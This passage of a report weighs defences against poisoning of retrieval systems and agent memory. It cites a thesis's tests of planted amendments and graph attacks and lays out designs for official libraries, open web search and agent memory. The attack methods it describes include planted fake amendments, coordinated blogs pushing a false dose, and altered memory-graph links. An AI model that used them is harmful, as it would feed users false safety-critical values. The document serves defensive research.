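
| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the system | 3 of 20 |
| Indexed, but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| Indexed and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

Excluding an honest document appeared to do no harm because the filter removed only the document's chunks. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording, that wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions. Filtering those descriptions too would stop more poisoned content, but the system would probably also lose most of the answers that depend on an unregistered amendment.

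Removing the graph would block this route, but the system could still retrieve poisoned chunks. When LightRAG retrieved only chunks, planted text lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 92 to 71 percent.

These results come from one student's unreviewed thesis, which used one model and a small collection. It tested the defences only against the graph attack, although planting ordinary text had worked on more questions (33 of 150, compared with 22). The attackers who tailored their passages to the defences each made only one attempt.

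### A closed official library

A strict provenance rule suits a library of building codes or medical guidelines if staff know all the legitimate publishers and the system applies the rule before indexing.

1. The system checks the hash or signature of each file on arrival. Anything not on the approved list goes to a waiting area that the indexing software can't access.
2. It builds chunks, summaries and graph descriptions only from approved files, and records which files contributed to each description. If staff withdraw a file, the system rebuilds those descriptions.
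3. It stores each document's edition and the date on which its rules take effect, and gives both in its answers.
4. A conflict model and a comparison of figures draw reviewers' attention to changes. Neither removes documents or withholds answers.

The third step is necessary because official rules change, and attackers can imitate such changes. He planted fake amendments for three rules. All 18 answers presented the fake value as current, but the scoring counted many as correct because they also mentioned the real value. One answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm, then said that a 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm.

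This design will wrongly exclude an amendment published this morning, a guideline reissued to correct one typo, an official letter that clarifies a rule, and useful guidance from professional bodies that nobody has registered. Excluding the amendment is the most dangerous of these errors, because the system will keep giving the old value. Until a reviewer has checked the amendment, the system can warn users that a change is awaiting approval without repeating the amendment's contents.

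The thesis recommends that people review every new file and every changed figure before indexing, and that a competent person check safety-critical values, such as those for escape routes, against the governing document. Wrong answers in the thesis sounded about as confident as right ones, so users can't tell from the tone when to check.

### Open web search

Nobody can list every legitimate publisher on the open web in advance. None of the studies described here tested a complete design for open web search, so this design combines parts that researchers tested separately.

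1. The system groups pages that have the same owner or nearly the same text, and limits how many places one group can take. It keeps at least one page from each group, so a reworded press release isn't lost altogether.
2. A fast screen removes pages only for clear faults, such as hidden instructions or meaningless text.
3. Credibility scores affect the order of pages and settle ties. They don't exclude unrated sites.
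4. The model answers from each page separately, and a conflict model compares the short answers. If independent sources disagree, the reply says so.
5. If a page claims that an important figure has changed, the system looks for the change on the responsible organisation's own site.

In the dose example, several planted blogs with one owner would count as one source for 80 mg, while the guideline, news report and forum post would each support 40 mg. If the regulator had lowered the dose to 30 mg and only a forum post had reported it, the fifth step might find the official notice. If it didn't, the reply could give 40 mg and mention the unconfirmed report. An attacker who planted blogs under four seemingly unrelated owners could still give 80 mg more support than 40 mg, so checking for an official notice is the main protection for high-stakes questions.

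Answering from ten pages separately takes ten model calls, and the NLI check adds to that. To save money, Mohanty and colleagues suggest using their panel only when the earlier layers are uncertain, but an attacker who gets past those layers would then avoid the panel too. It is safer to choose by subject and run the full check on every question about health, law or money. If those made up 10 percent of questions, the learned scorer and the NLI check would together average 6 + 0.1 × 7,258 = 732 ms per question on the desktop computer used in the timing test. Users asking those questions would still wait more than seven seconds, so a real service would need faster hardware or a smaller check.

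This design will wrongly remove security articles that quote malicious instructions. It will give too little space to unrelated authors on the same blogging platform, because their pages seem to have one owner. First reports and correct minority views will often appear only as unconfirmed claims, and some specialist pages will rank low because nobody has rated them.

People can't review every search, but they can regularly check a sample of removed pages and handle appeals from publishers. They should also look at unfamiliar sites that suddenly appear in results for many medical or financial questions.

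### An agent's memory

An agent's memory mixes things the user said, emails, web pages, tool outputs and the agent's own notes. Excluding everything untrusted would make the memory useless, and a trust weight in the ranking worked poorly in the Aegis tests. A better approach is to treat answers and actions differently, because a wrong answer does less harm than a wrong payment. None of the studies tested the whole combination.

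1. When the system saves an item, it records the channel and keeps a link to the original. A summary gets the label of its least trusted source.
2. A learned screen checks incoming text for instructions before the system stores it.
3. The system searches trusted and untrusted memories separately and gives each a fixed number of places in the prompt. It also limits how many of the untrusted places one source can take.
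4. The agent can use an untrusted memory in an answer if it names the source.
5. A payment, a message to someone else or a deletion has to satisfy Louck's origin rule, through two independent trusted sources or the user's approval.

If the memory is a graph, the links between items need origin labels as well. Fei and colleagues studied an attack that changes a memory's links, and so changes which records the agent retrieves. A defence that checks only the origin of those records can't detect this attack.

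Suppose an agent has a booking for a 7:40 flight and then receives an email giving the time as 9:40. It can't tell whether the airline or an attacker sent the email. If the user asks about the flight, the agent can report both times and their sources. But it has to ask the user before changing the time of their taxi to the airport.

This design will block or delay some legitimate actions, including those based on a real invoice with new bank details, a correction in a colleague's shared document or a genuine change of flight. It will also treat notes saved before labelling began as untrusted, even if they came from the user.

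The user is the right person to review an action, and should see the original text and the channel it came through instead of the agent's summary, which may omit warning signs. Too many requests will probably teach users to approve everything, so the agent should ask only about actions that are damaging or hard to undo. An administrator should decide which tools to trust and check those decisions regularly, because one wrong label would let through everything the tool returns.
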